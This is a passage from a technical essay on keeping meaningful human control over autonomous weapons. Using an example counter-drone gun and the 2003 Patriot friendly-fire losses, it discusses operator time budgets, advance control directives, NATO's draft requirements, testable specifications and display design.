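Adding operators has limited benefit. Two operators who each check two drones need a median of 70 seconds, but they have only 65. A third operator doesn't fix this, because someone still has to check two drones. With four operators, each has one drone, but the chance that at least one of them needs more than 60 seconds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, if their times are independent. Three more seats would also require twelve more people, most of whom would have nothing to do on most nights.

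Extending the radar's range from 3,000 m to 5,100 m would also require a better antenna or about eight times as much power, because the power needed rises with the fourth power of the range. The radar would cover nearly three times the area and so pick up far more birds and light aircraft, each of which could take up some of the operator's time. At five kilometres the camera might show only a dot, in which case the operator could not use the extra seconds to identify the object. A programme should therefore calculate the time budget from the distance at which the operator can identify an object, if that is shorter than the radar's detection range.

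### Matching control to the target and the setting

The time budget doesn't settle what a crew ought to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules for this in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC. They think human control has to prevent malfunctions from turning into unlawful attacks, keep somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. They argue that no single form of control suits every weapon. Requiring human approval in every case would ban missile defences that few people object to, while always letting people decide at the planning stage would allow weapons to search for targets among civilians.

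Their rules have an "if-then" form. The "if" part specifies what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part specifies a level of control on Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, slightly reworded so that level 4 means supervision with the power to override. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, later revised the rules:

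| If | Then |
|---|---|
| No exception applies | A human selects the target, or chooses among the program's suggestions (levels 1 and 2) |
| Planners have already chosen the target | A human approves the attack after checking that nothing relevant has changed (level 3) |
| The targets are people or occupied vehicles in a setting without civilians, such as the high seas | A human approves the attack after checking for wounded or surrendering people (level 3) |
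| The weapon only defends against objects | A human supervises and can override (level 4) |
| The weapon loiters, uses learned decision-making or operates in a swarm | A reason to require levels 1 and 2 |
| No human is involved after activation | Not acceptable (level 5), apart from very tightly limited uses |

States would have to agree on each exception internationally. They haven't, but a design team can still use the rules to test its reasoning.

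The gun looks like a candidate for level 4 because the drones it shoots at are uncrewed. However, the sample rule for such weapons also requires a "sufficiently structured" setting, and a flight path with unannounced helicopters hardly qualifies. A classifier that learned from examples would be another reason for more human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not specify which consideration takes priority when they conflict. One solution is to set different rules for different sectors, so that the operator can veto shots over the open country to the south but must approve each shot to the north, near the flight path.

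That division would satisfy the rules reasonably well, but the person giving approval in the north could still check only one drone in a raid of four. An enemy who learns of this will attack from the north. The base would have to accept that some of those drones get through, or pay for the longer range. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise a similar problem with defences that must react in a split second, and suggest a special regime for them. It could include a display that uses colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles.

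### The case for deciding beforehand

Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* for exercising control in advance. If a fast drone leaves a gun's operator 25 seconds to decide, a commander who set the gun's limits the day before had more time to think about civilians. People can train to make some ethical decisions faster, she argues, but they cannot speed up careful reflection. Careful judgment in the moment is also difficult when one person has to follow many systems at once, or when a slow system, such as a submarine drone crossing an ocean, does so little that its supervisor stops paying attention.

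Her solution is an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The directive describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather for which the directive is valid, the missions it authorises, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The commander prepares it with lawyers and technical experts, using simulations that slow down fast weapons and speed up slow ones. At a tenth of normal speed, the operator's 25 seconds become more than four minutes, long enough to discuss what the gun should do if a helicopter appears.

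A directive for the gun might authorise it to engage small drones over the southern fields for ten minutes at a time, forbid fire towards the market on Saturdays, and withdraw permission if the line to air traffic control fails. Devitt thinks a commander who signs such a document on partial information cannot be fully morally responsible for the result. If the manufacturer has shown the commander only its best trials, the signature does little to make the commander responsible.

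Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They base it on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They object that human control depends on communication links an enemy will try to jam, and that it sacrifices the speed armed forces want from autonomy. They use "control" to mean direct oversight with the ability to intervene, so their objections do not apply to prior control, which van Diggelen and others also count as control.

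The two versions differ in how much they leave to the machine. Devitt's directive authorises particular actions, while Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to show "disciplined initiative" within the commander's intent. But in their own review of the principles of mission command, they rate mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, intent and initiative as only partly applicable. Given orders to stop drones, the gun might fire at a medical helicopter merely because the orders did not mention helicopters, which a soldier would not do. An explicit list of permitted actions therefore seems safer for this weapon than a statement of purpose.

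### When circumstances change after activation

The main objection to prior control is that circumstances can change before the weapon fires, as with the bus that returns to civilian service. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise it against the Dutch government's argument that commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They accept that control at this stage may work for targets whose existence and position planners already know. But when a weapon searches for its own targets among civilians, the state still owes those civilians a duty of care and no longer has anyone who can act on it.

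Amoroso and Tamburrini's main example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can fly over an area for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars. They also consider a harder case, the British Brimstone missile, which can look for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has designated. The missile can't loiter, so the operator must already believe that there are valid targets in the box. They still reject this mode, though they call it borderline, because the missile effectively selects which vehicle to hit. An earlier version that had only this mode did not comply with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

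Devitt admits that evidence from medicine also supports the objection. Advance care directives have helped in some settings, such as with dementia patients, but many studies have failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations beforehand are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that commanders can limit a directive to the few functions they can plan for. This only partly answers the objection, because the problem in medicine was mostly changing circumstances, which are also common in war.

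A better reply is to keep the activation period short. Suppose something relevant changes near the airfield at random, once every ten hours on average. Then the chance of a change within t hours of activation is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is under 2% for ten minutes and about 59% for nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly concede that limits set beforehand can be enough if they restrict the time and area so severely that the targeting decisions are reliably traceable to human operators. The gun might meet this condition for ten minutes over empty fields, but a weapon that loiters all day would not.

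Devitt also wants the system to compare what it senses with the conditions described in the directive. The gun could then stop by itself if visibility fell below the agreed limit or the line to air traffic control failed. It could not react to changes its sensors don't detect, such as a football match moving to a field beneath its line of fire.

Defenders of prior control can also point out that people who decide in the moment make terrible mistakes. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 article, treats the debate about control as one about allocating roles, and compares two mistaken attacks. In 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort, American fighter pilots looked at two American helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1999, an American aircraft dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. Planners had had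 time to study the fixed target, but they had chosen the wrong building. The second case counts against prior control, since more time to deliberate doesn't help if the information is wrong. The article proposes that uncertainty should determine how much human control an engagement needs, and for now it rules out autonomous weapons in very uncertain engagements. It also suggests that certifying weapons may matter more than demanding control over them.

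The most practical solution for the gun is to combine both kinds of control and change what the crew watches. During a raid, nobody can check four drones in 65 seconds, but the crew commander may be able to check whether the assumptions behind the limits still hold. If a helicopter is coming, the crew can close the northern sector with one command, and nobody has to identify anything on the radar first. A helicopter at 60 m/s needs 33 seconds to fly the two kilometres from the flight path to the fence. That may be enough time to close the sector if air traffic control has the crew's number and the crew commander is not already on another call.

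## Writing requirements for human control that can be tested

The crew of the example gun can close the northern sector with one command only if the gun accepts such a command, and the supplier will probably not include this function unless the contract requires it. The decisions about who checks what, and how long a check may take, therefore have to become system requirements. According to Boardman and McNeish, each requirement should be testable, unambiguous and necessary for the product to be acceptable. Designers work from the requirements, testers check the weapon against them, and the customer uses them to accept or reject it. If a requirement is vague, each group can interpret it differently.

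### What makes a requirement usable

"The operator shall have meaningful control" is a bad requirement because it leaves open what the operator controls, in what conditions, and how much control is enough. A supplier could fit a stop button and claim to comply, and the ministry could not prove otherwise. The requirement also makes the supplier responsible for things the ministry decides, such as how many people are on shift and how tired they are.

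A usable requirement contains one demand, a measurable threshold, the conditions under which it applies and an acceptance test. Combining two demands can obscure a failure. If the display must "show a camera image and let the operator stop the gun within four seconds", a gun with an excellent image and a seven-second stop meets half the requirement, and a project manager who is short of time will be tempted to record it as partly compliant. If the demands are written as two requirements, the gun fails one of them.

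A threshold must specify which statistic it applies to, such as the average or a percentile. Suppose operators take a median of three seconds to stop the gun, and more than six seconds in one case out of twenty. If the times follow a skewed (lognormal) distribution, the average is about 3.3 seconds, so the gun meets a limit of "four seconds on average". But about a quarter of the stops take longer than four seconds, so the gun would fail a limit of "four seconds in 95% of trials".

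If a requirement doesn't state the test conditions, the supplier can test at noon, with one drone on the display and its own engineers at the console. Training is easy to neglect. If the requirement says only "trained operators" and the operators fail the test, the supplier can reply that they needed another week of training. The requirement should name the course and its length.

Writing the test together with the requirement exposes ambiguities while they are still easy to fix. For the four-second stop, the clock could start when the warning appears or when the operator presses the key. It could stop when the gun receives the command or when the last round leaves the barrel. These interpretations can differ by several seconds, and a supplier has a strong incentive to choose the one that gives the shortest time.

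### The six dimensions and their blanks

NATO's research group on human control, HFM-330, worked on this problem for four years. It started from six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree, that an earlier NATO team had developed. The group's working description of human control is that people can make informed choices in time to influence a system, either to bring about a desired effect or to prevent an undesired one, immediately or later. An earlier description, by Boardman and a colleague, mentioned only the best possible operational outcomes. The newer one is better for writing requirements because it includes preventing undesired effects, such as a wrong shot.

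The group then drafted example requirements for each dimension, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. Square brackets mark the values that each project has to supply from its own analysis:

| Dimension | What the draft would have the system provide | The question for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | [Sufficient freedom of choice] to affect its behaviour | Can the operator cancel one shot without shutting down the whole gun? |
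| Ability to influence | [Sufficient functionality] to affect its behaviour, and a way to limit its effects, for example by time, area or permitted action | How quickly does a stop command work, and can the crew close one sector? |
| Time | [Sufficient time] to understand, predict, decide and act | How many seconds does the operator get for each object? |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for a [sufficiently accurate] understanding of the present, and of any future period without supervision | Can the operator recognise a helicopter, and does the commander know when the market is open? |
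| Understanding of the system | Information for a [sufficiently accurate] understanding of its state | Has the gun stopped, or has the command only left the shelter? |
| Ability to predict | Information to predict its behaviour with [sufficient accuracy], and suitable training environments | Can the commander foresee what the gun will do about a balloon? |

The drafts leave nearly everything that people disagree about in brackets for each project to fill in. One project could replace [sufficient time] with two seconds and another with sixty, and both would have followed the template. The group could hardly have chosen one number to suit every weapon, and it expected projects to add acceptance tests, probably with users in live or simulated conditions. But if a programme copies the drafts into a contract without filling in the blanks, the contract will be no more specific than the phrase "meaningful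 control".

The requirement for limits on the system's effects has no blanks to fill in, and a tester could use it almost as written. But it requires only "one or more" kinds of limit, so a supplier could meet it by providing a timer but no way to close a sector.

The draft requirements for freedom of choice and ability to influence are hard to tell apart, since both concern affecting the system's behaviour. One way to separate them is to look at the consequences of each choice for the operator. If the gun needs two minutes to restart after a cancelled shot, the cancel key works, but an operator facing four drones will hardly dare to press it. The operator then has the ability to influence the gun but little freedom of choice.

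The group's final report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (dated December 2025, released 14 January 2026), opens by sorting control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several), and whether it is direct or indirect. A team should settle these three questions before filling in a blank such as [sufficient time], which might be a minute for the gun's operator but an afternoon for the commander who sets the limits.

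The report also contains 17 possible approaches to ensuring control, covering technical design practices, situational awareness and organisational training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. A model relates these approaches to levels from the human-machine system to organisations and society. This breadth can help a project decide which parts of control belong in a supplier's contract and which belong in orders or training, though the project still has to work out its own thresholds.

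### Five requirements for the gun

A full specification for the gun would contain hundreds of requirements. These five fill in some of NATO's blanks, and all of them assume operators and commanders who have completed a standard two-week course:

| Name | Demand | Threshold | Conditions | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The gun shall give the operator time to check an object before it is too late to decide | At least 60 seconds | One drone at 30 m/s, in rain | Fly target drones towards the installed gun and log the interval |
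| Stop | The operator shall be able to stop the gun after a warning reaches the crew | Last round leaves the barrel within 4 seconds in 95% of trials | Night, winter gloves, three drones on the display | Give crews unannounced warnings during simulated raids, using the real console, link and gun |
| Image | The display shall show an image from which operators recognise harmless objects | 95% of harmless objects recognised | Object 2,550 m away, in rain, by day and night | Operators judge images of helicopters, balloons, birds and drones |
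| Confirmation | The display shall show "stopped" only when the gun has stopped | No false confirmation in the whole test series | Link working, jammed, or failing during a burst | Cut the link at random moments and compare the display with the gun |
| Prediction | The gun shall behave as its commander expects | 90% of predictions correct | Half the situations lie outside normal use | Commanders predict whether the gun will fire; testers then run the same situations in a simulator |

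The distance in the image requirement follows from the time requirement. If the gun's software uses ten of its 15 seconds before the alert and five after the operator's decision, a drone at 30 m/s must still be 750 m away at the decision for the gun to engage it at 600 m. Sixty seconds before the decision, the drone is 2,550 m away. If the camera shows only a dot until the drone is within 1,500 m, the operator has a useful image for only 25 seconds, even though the interval in the test log is a minute or more. Different teams could easily write these two requirements without noticing that one depends on the other.

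The image requirement is also incomplete, because an operator who calls everything harmless would get a perfect score. It needs to be paired with a requirement for recognising hostile drones, tested on the same images. Freedom of choice needs a separate requirement, for example that the gun is ready for the next object within two seconds of a cancelled shot.

### Which numbers come from measurement

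Engineers can measure how long operators take. They can't measure how long operators ought to have, because that depends on which mistakes the commander and the ministry are willing to accept. Most of the thresholds combine a measurement with a choice of this kind:

| Number | What to measure | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | How long checks take | How many of the slow checks to allow for |
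| 4 seconds | Reaction times, link delays and helicopter speeds | How early to interrupt the base's defence for an aircraft |
| 95% of harmless objects | How many operators recognise | How many misjudged objects a year are acceptable |
| No false confirmation | How often one occurs in tests | That a single one is too many |
| 90% of predictions | How well commanders predict | How often the gun may surprise its commander |

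Sixty seconds is enough for 95% of the operator's checks. Covering 99% would take 75 seconds, assuming the same skewed distribution. The radar must then detect the drone at 600 + 30 × (15 + 75) = 3,300 m instead of 3,000 m, which takes almost 50% more power with the same antenna. Choosing between 95% and 99% is a value judgement, but an engineer can at least calculate the extra detection range and power that 99% requires.

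The four-second stop also depends on a choice about distance. If an air traffic controller takes four seconds to pass on a warning and rounds stay dangerous for three seconds after they leave the barrel, a helicopter at 60 m/s covers 660 m before the sky ahead of it is safe. The controller must give the warning while the helicopter is still at least that far from the danger area. If a bidder offers a six-second stop, it is more useful to judge the offer by its effect on this distance than by the two extra seconds alone. The distance grows to 780 m, and more helicopters will interrupt the base's defence.

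Percentages can make a threshold look stricter than it is. If ten harmless objects reach the operator each week, an operator who recognises 95% of them misjudges about 26 a year, and one who recognises 99% misjudges about five. A commander who sees these figures may well insist on 99%, though testers would then need many more trials to show that the gun meets that threshold. No engineer should choose the threshold alone. A sensible record would give the measurement, the threshold chosen, and the name of the person who chose it after taking legal advice.

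The last number in the table, 90%, is almost entirely a choice. The team can measure how often commanders correctly predict what the gun will do, but it still has to decide how often is enough. It could also set separate thresholds for different errors, because their consequences differ. A commander who wrongly expects the gun to fire at a drone leaves a gap in the base's defence, while one who wrongly expects it not to fire at a balloon may kill somebody beneath its line of fire.

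### From the law to the display

Traceability means that people can follow each requirement upwards to the reason for it and downwards to the design features and tests that implement it. For the camera image, the chain starts with one of the duties of precaution:

1. The law requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target.
2. The user requirement is that the crew can tell hostile drones from other objects before the gun fires.
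3. The system requirement is that operators recognise 95% of harmless objects at 2,550 m.
4. Requirements for the parts follow. The camera must make a half-metre drone at least 12 pixels wide, the link must carry the video with less than a second's delay, and the software must not discard it.
5. The display opens the image beside the alert, without the operator asking for it, and keeps it there until the operator decides.
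6. In the test, operators judge images that have passed through the real camera, link and display.

The fourth step can lead to parts of the weapon that seem unrelated to the display. If 12 pixels cover half a metre, an image 2,000 pixels wide covers about 83 m at that distance. The radar must therefore locate the drone to within about 40 m, or the camera will miss it. Anyone who later proposes a cheaper, less precise radar can follow the links upwards and see that it would affect target verification.

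Lawyers can use the links in the other direction. If the ministry wants to move the gun from open country to a town, they can look up which requirements depended on the original setting and ask engineers to check them again. The links also reveal gaps in the requirements. None of the five traces to proportionality, so the gun could pass every test even if its commander had no idea where the debris would fall. The specification needs at least one more requirement, for a map of where rounds and debris could land in every permitted direction of fire.

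A complete chain can still contain a bad inference. The step from the second item to the third holds only if an operator who can recognise helicopters, balloons and birds can also tell hostile drones from other objects. A quadcopter with a grenade and one with a news camera might differ by only a few pixels. The record should include this weakness, or a reviewer may take the chain as proof that the crew can verify every target.

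### Other starting points

A team could also begin with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Testers could check this by running pairs of scenarios that are identical except for one fact that ought to matter, such as whether people are standing beneath the line of fire. If the gun and its crew behave the same way in both, they are not responding to that reason. A team using only the six dimensions might miss this test, because they describe what people can do rather than whether the outcome changes when it should. Tracing requires at least one person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it, which leads to requirements for people as well as equipment. For example, a commander might have to pass the prediction test personally before signing an order to activate the gun.

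Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derive four properties from these conditions to help designers. The morally significant situations in which the system may operate should be explicitly defined. People and machines should have compatible representations of what is going on. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The machine's actions should be explicitly linked to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The third property is a useful check on the gun's organisation, because it would expose an arrangement in which a junior operator takes the blame for wrong shots but needs permission to stop them. The properties have the same blanks as NATO's drafts. For example, somebody must still decide how closely the operator's picture of the sky has to match the software's.

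The philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed value hierarchies, a method in which designers turn a general value into norms, and the norms into specific design requirements. Each lower item serves the one above it. Ilse Verdiesen has applied the method to autonomous weapons. For the gun, the value might be accountability, and the norm might be that investigators can find out why each shot happened. The design requirement could then be that the gun stores the image, the software's label and every command for 90 days.

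A specification that covered only the six dimensions could easily omit that record, since those dimensions mostly concern what somebody can do before or during an engagement. The method's weakness is that other requirements could follow from the same value equally well. A second team might derive a rule that two people must approve each shot, and nothing in the hierarchy would show which team was right. People may also disagree about the values themselves. The method usefully makes such disagreements visible, but it doesn't resolve them.

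Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, combines work from defence, automated driving and healthcare into nine principles for any autonomous system. They include tracking and tracing, involving a broad range of stakeholders, and looking at the whole system. He also distinguishes proximal control, by people close to the operation, from distal control, by people such as designers and regulators. His principle on updating, that designers and regulators should be able to correct the system after an evaluation, adds to the gun's specification. The contract could require the supplier to investigate every false "stopped" message within a week.

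The other is redundancy, which Calvert says theories of meaningful human control lack. For the gun, it could mean that no single failure removes the ability to stop it. If the data link were jammed, an operator could still stop the gun over a buried cable, or a guard could use a switch beside it. Redundancy is ordinary safety engineering, but philosophers and lawyers have said surprisingly little about it.

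Calvert also describes an earlier model for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. A score could help a team compare designs, but a contract would still need separate thresholds, because excellent training doesn't compensate for a stop command that arrives too late.

Some proposals deal more directly with military practice. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Kwik starts from awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, prediction and accountability. Calvert objects that this framework concentrates on the operator and leaves out other people who influence the weapon. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, uses a list of characteristics by Boutin and Woodcock that includes explicit rules of use and precisely defined objectives, targets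 and restrictions. According to the paper, standard army procedures already reflect these characteristics. If that is right, some of the gun's requirements belong in the commander's orders, and the supplier only has to make sure the gun can accept and enforce those orders.

NATO's drafts are still the best starting point for a contract because they already describe what a system has to provide. The other approaches are better for finding what the first draft left out, such as the paired scenarios, the stored record and the second way to stop. Van Diggelen also concludes that no single solution exists and that designers need to combine methods.

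### How control loses to range and cost

A well-written requirement can still be dropped when money, weight or time runs short. Suppose a ministry scores bids for the gun by giving 40% of the marks to range, 30% to price, 20% to weight and 10% to control. One bid scores 70, 60, 70 and 90 out of 100 on these criteria, for a total of 69. A competing bid leaves out the camera link and uses the savings for a better gun. It scores 85, 80, 80 and 20, for a total of 76, and wins. The ministry then buys a gun that gives its operator no image, although nobody decided that the operator could do without one. The ministry can prevent this by making the control requirements pass or fail and scoring only the bids that pass.

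Small design changes can also add up to a loss of human control. The gun's operator has 65 seconds for each object and needs 60. A higher radar threshold uses two of the spare seconds, a heavier gun mount that turns more slowly uses another two, and encryption on the data link uses the last one. Each change is reasonable, and the gun still meets its requirement after all three, but another change that uses even half a second would leave the operator too little time. One person should manage the whole time budget, and other teams should need that person's agreement before they use any of the margin.

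Speed is the most difficult pressure on these requirements. If the enemy switches to faster drones that leave the operator only 25 seconds, the programme could buy a longer-range radar, which takes years and a lot of money, or it could edit a document that afternoon to lower the required time from 60 seconds to 25. After a symposium on human control in information warfare, NATO warned of human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)". It also called for better ways to measure control, which would help here because control is easier to give up when the loss isn't measured.

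The people who want to relax a requirement may have a good case, though. If the gun holds its fire for a minute while a drone approaches a hangar full of people, the delay could kill them. And if a specification marks 300 requirements as mandatory, managers will soon find ways to waive them. A team should reserve mandatory status for a few, such as the stop command, truthful confirmation and the limits on where the gun may fire. If the gun cannot meet one of these, the ministry can restrict its use instead of lowering the threshold. For example, it could allow automatic fire only over the empty fields to the south until the better radar arrives.

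A mandatory requirement also needs an owner with a reason to defend it. The airfield's commander, who will have to order the gun into action and answer for the results, would be a better choice than the project manager, whom ministries usually judge by cost and delivery date. Owners change jobs, so the record should name the post as well as the person. A waiver should require the owner's signature, an expiry date, and a description of what the crew will do differently in the meantime.

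Links to the safety case offer more protection. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose the safety case for the gun assumes that an aircraft enters the danger area in one engagement out of 1,000, and that operators stop the gun in time in 95% of those engagements. The gun will then fire while an aircraft is in danger about once in 20,000 engagements. If a slower stop command reduces the operators' success rate to 80%, the gun will do so about once in 5,000. The safety engineers would have to rewrite their argument, and the official who approves the gun would see that the risk had quadrupled.

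This works only if the safety case covers people outside the fence and the 95% comes from trials. Boardman and McNeish recommend treating the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in its own right and assessing it with usability tests and regular reviews of the design and function allocation. The gun's team could enter "operator cannot stop in time" in its risk register at the start of the project, with the four-second requirement as the proposed remedy. Until a trial shows that crews can meet that requirement, the safety engineers should not count on the operator at all.

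## Designing displays, controls and training

The gun's crew can stop a shot within four seconds only if they notice that something is wrong, know which key to press and understand what it will do. An interface is the hardware and software operators use to monitor a weapon and give it commands. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface gives operators effective control only if it is highly usable and they are adequately trained. She expects both conditions to become harder to meet as weapons gain autonomy, because the displays and the training will both become more complex. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time and a way to intervene, and warns that even then automation bias can prevent effective supervision.

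In 2003, crews of Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft even though they had a display, a means of stopping an engagement and the training that the Army prescribed.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot entered service in 1984 with two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the developers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to approve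 each step. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in the automatic mode, despite reports of near misses. Hawley thinks the mode's main defect was that it was almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. When no answer came, they fired, killing both airmen. American investigators found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

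The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises many more contributory factors found by the RAF's board of inquiry. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent matched those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

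The crew's IFF check was also weaker than it looked, because the criteria for classifying a track as a missile already included the lack of an IFF reply. When the crew got no reply, they were largely rechecking evidence the software had already used. A call to air traffic control would have been an independent check.

It is unclear whether the crew had time for one. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited for its flight path to change. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two accounts may measure the time from different events. Even a full minute might not have helped, because the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

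After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as the first launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, whom CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

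An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. The standby procedure had made the director's job harder because it turned an order that sounds preparatory into an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, counting nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It thought the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Patriot also mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, which is once per 20,500 flights but 18% of its 11 engagements. An operator who is about to fire needs to know the 18% figure, but long experience of aircraft passing safely would suggest only the much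 lower rate per flight.

In 2004, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory investigated how the Army had got into this position. They found that a series of operational tests had already exposed the misclassification problem, but the Army had neither fully fixed it in software nor told crews about it through training or procedures. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned of many of these dangers in a 1992 paper, which gives him a stake in this explanation. A study of two accidents also can't separate the effect of automation from that of a broken IFF. The full official reports are classified, and the investigation of the F/A-18 loss took more than 20 months to appear (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). However, the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, and said this would require changes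 to software, displays and training.

As the quickest remedy, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles during the war. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017, although Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

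The Army also rewrote software and tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, so that engagements would no longer depend on two people in a van. Hawley reports that when the Army tested these changes, mistaken engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. By 2017 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught trainees how to question its classifications. Hawley says similar incidents still happened in tests when events departed from the script.

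### What the display should show

A better display might have saved the F/A-18 if it had told the tactical director that "ready" meant "fire". The example gun's operator needs the same kind of information, along with the evidence for each classification:

| The operator needs to see | A choice for the gun | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The gun's state | The mode and readiness that the gun itself reports, with the age of the report | The operator overlooks that the report is ten seconds old |
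| The evidence | Camera image, height, speed, and whether the object is climbing or descending | There is too much to read in 65 seconds |
| The uncertainty | The most likely alternative beside the label, such as "drone, possibly balloon" | The software is confident about an object it has never met |
| The next action | "Fires in 12 seconds unless cancelled" | The countdown draws attention away from the image |
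| The limits in force | The sector drawn on the map, with the minutes and engagements left | The limits are accurate but no longer suit the traffic |

The evidence should include the source of each item, so that the operator can tell a second source from a repetition of the first. Patriot's operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon is quick to read, which helps in a raid, but it looks the same whether the object fits the criteria well or only just. The gun's display could keep the icons on the map and show the evidence for the next object the operator has to decide about.

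A display can mislead people even when the sensors are right, as happened on the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, yet crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The large screens did not show altitude. To find out whether the aircraft was climbing, somebody had to read a number on a small display, remember it and compare it with the next one, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. An arrow beside the aircraft's symbol could have shown whether it was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) groups the Vincennes with the Patriot losses as accidents to which flaws in software development and acquisition contributed. Hawley could find no mention of the Vincennes in the Patriot programme's human factors documents, although people in his field had discussed it widely.

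Showing uncertainty as a percentage can also mislead operators when the mix of traffic changes. "Hostile, 90%" is useful only if about nine in ten objects with that score are hostile at this airfield. Suppose the supplier calibrated the gun's scores when 80% of the objects were hostile drones. The odds that an object was hostile were 4 to 1 before the software looked at it and 9 to 1 after it scored 90%, so the software's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25. If the share of hostile drones drops to 50%, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to only 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. The display will still show 90% until somebody recalibrates it. The team should either update the scores as traffic changes or show a few broad categories, which at least look less precise.

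### Silence, alarms and stopping

If nobody responds to an alert in supervised automatic mode, the gun fires. An operator who doesn't respond may have looked at the image and agreed, may be helping the crew commander with an urgent call, or may never have received the alert because the link failed. Designers can distinguish some of these cases by having the console confirm that the alert appeared and that the operator opened the image. The gun could then fire without a response only if it had both confirmations. In the northern sector, it would still need explicit approval for every shot.

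Under this rule, the gun will let through drones in a raid if the operator has no time to open their images. People can also learn to open images without looking at them. But the rule prevents the worst case, in which the gun treats a lost link as consent. When the operator does not respond, the gun's log should record that there was no response, never that there was approval, or an investigator will later conclude that the operator agreed.

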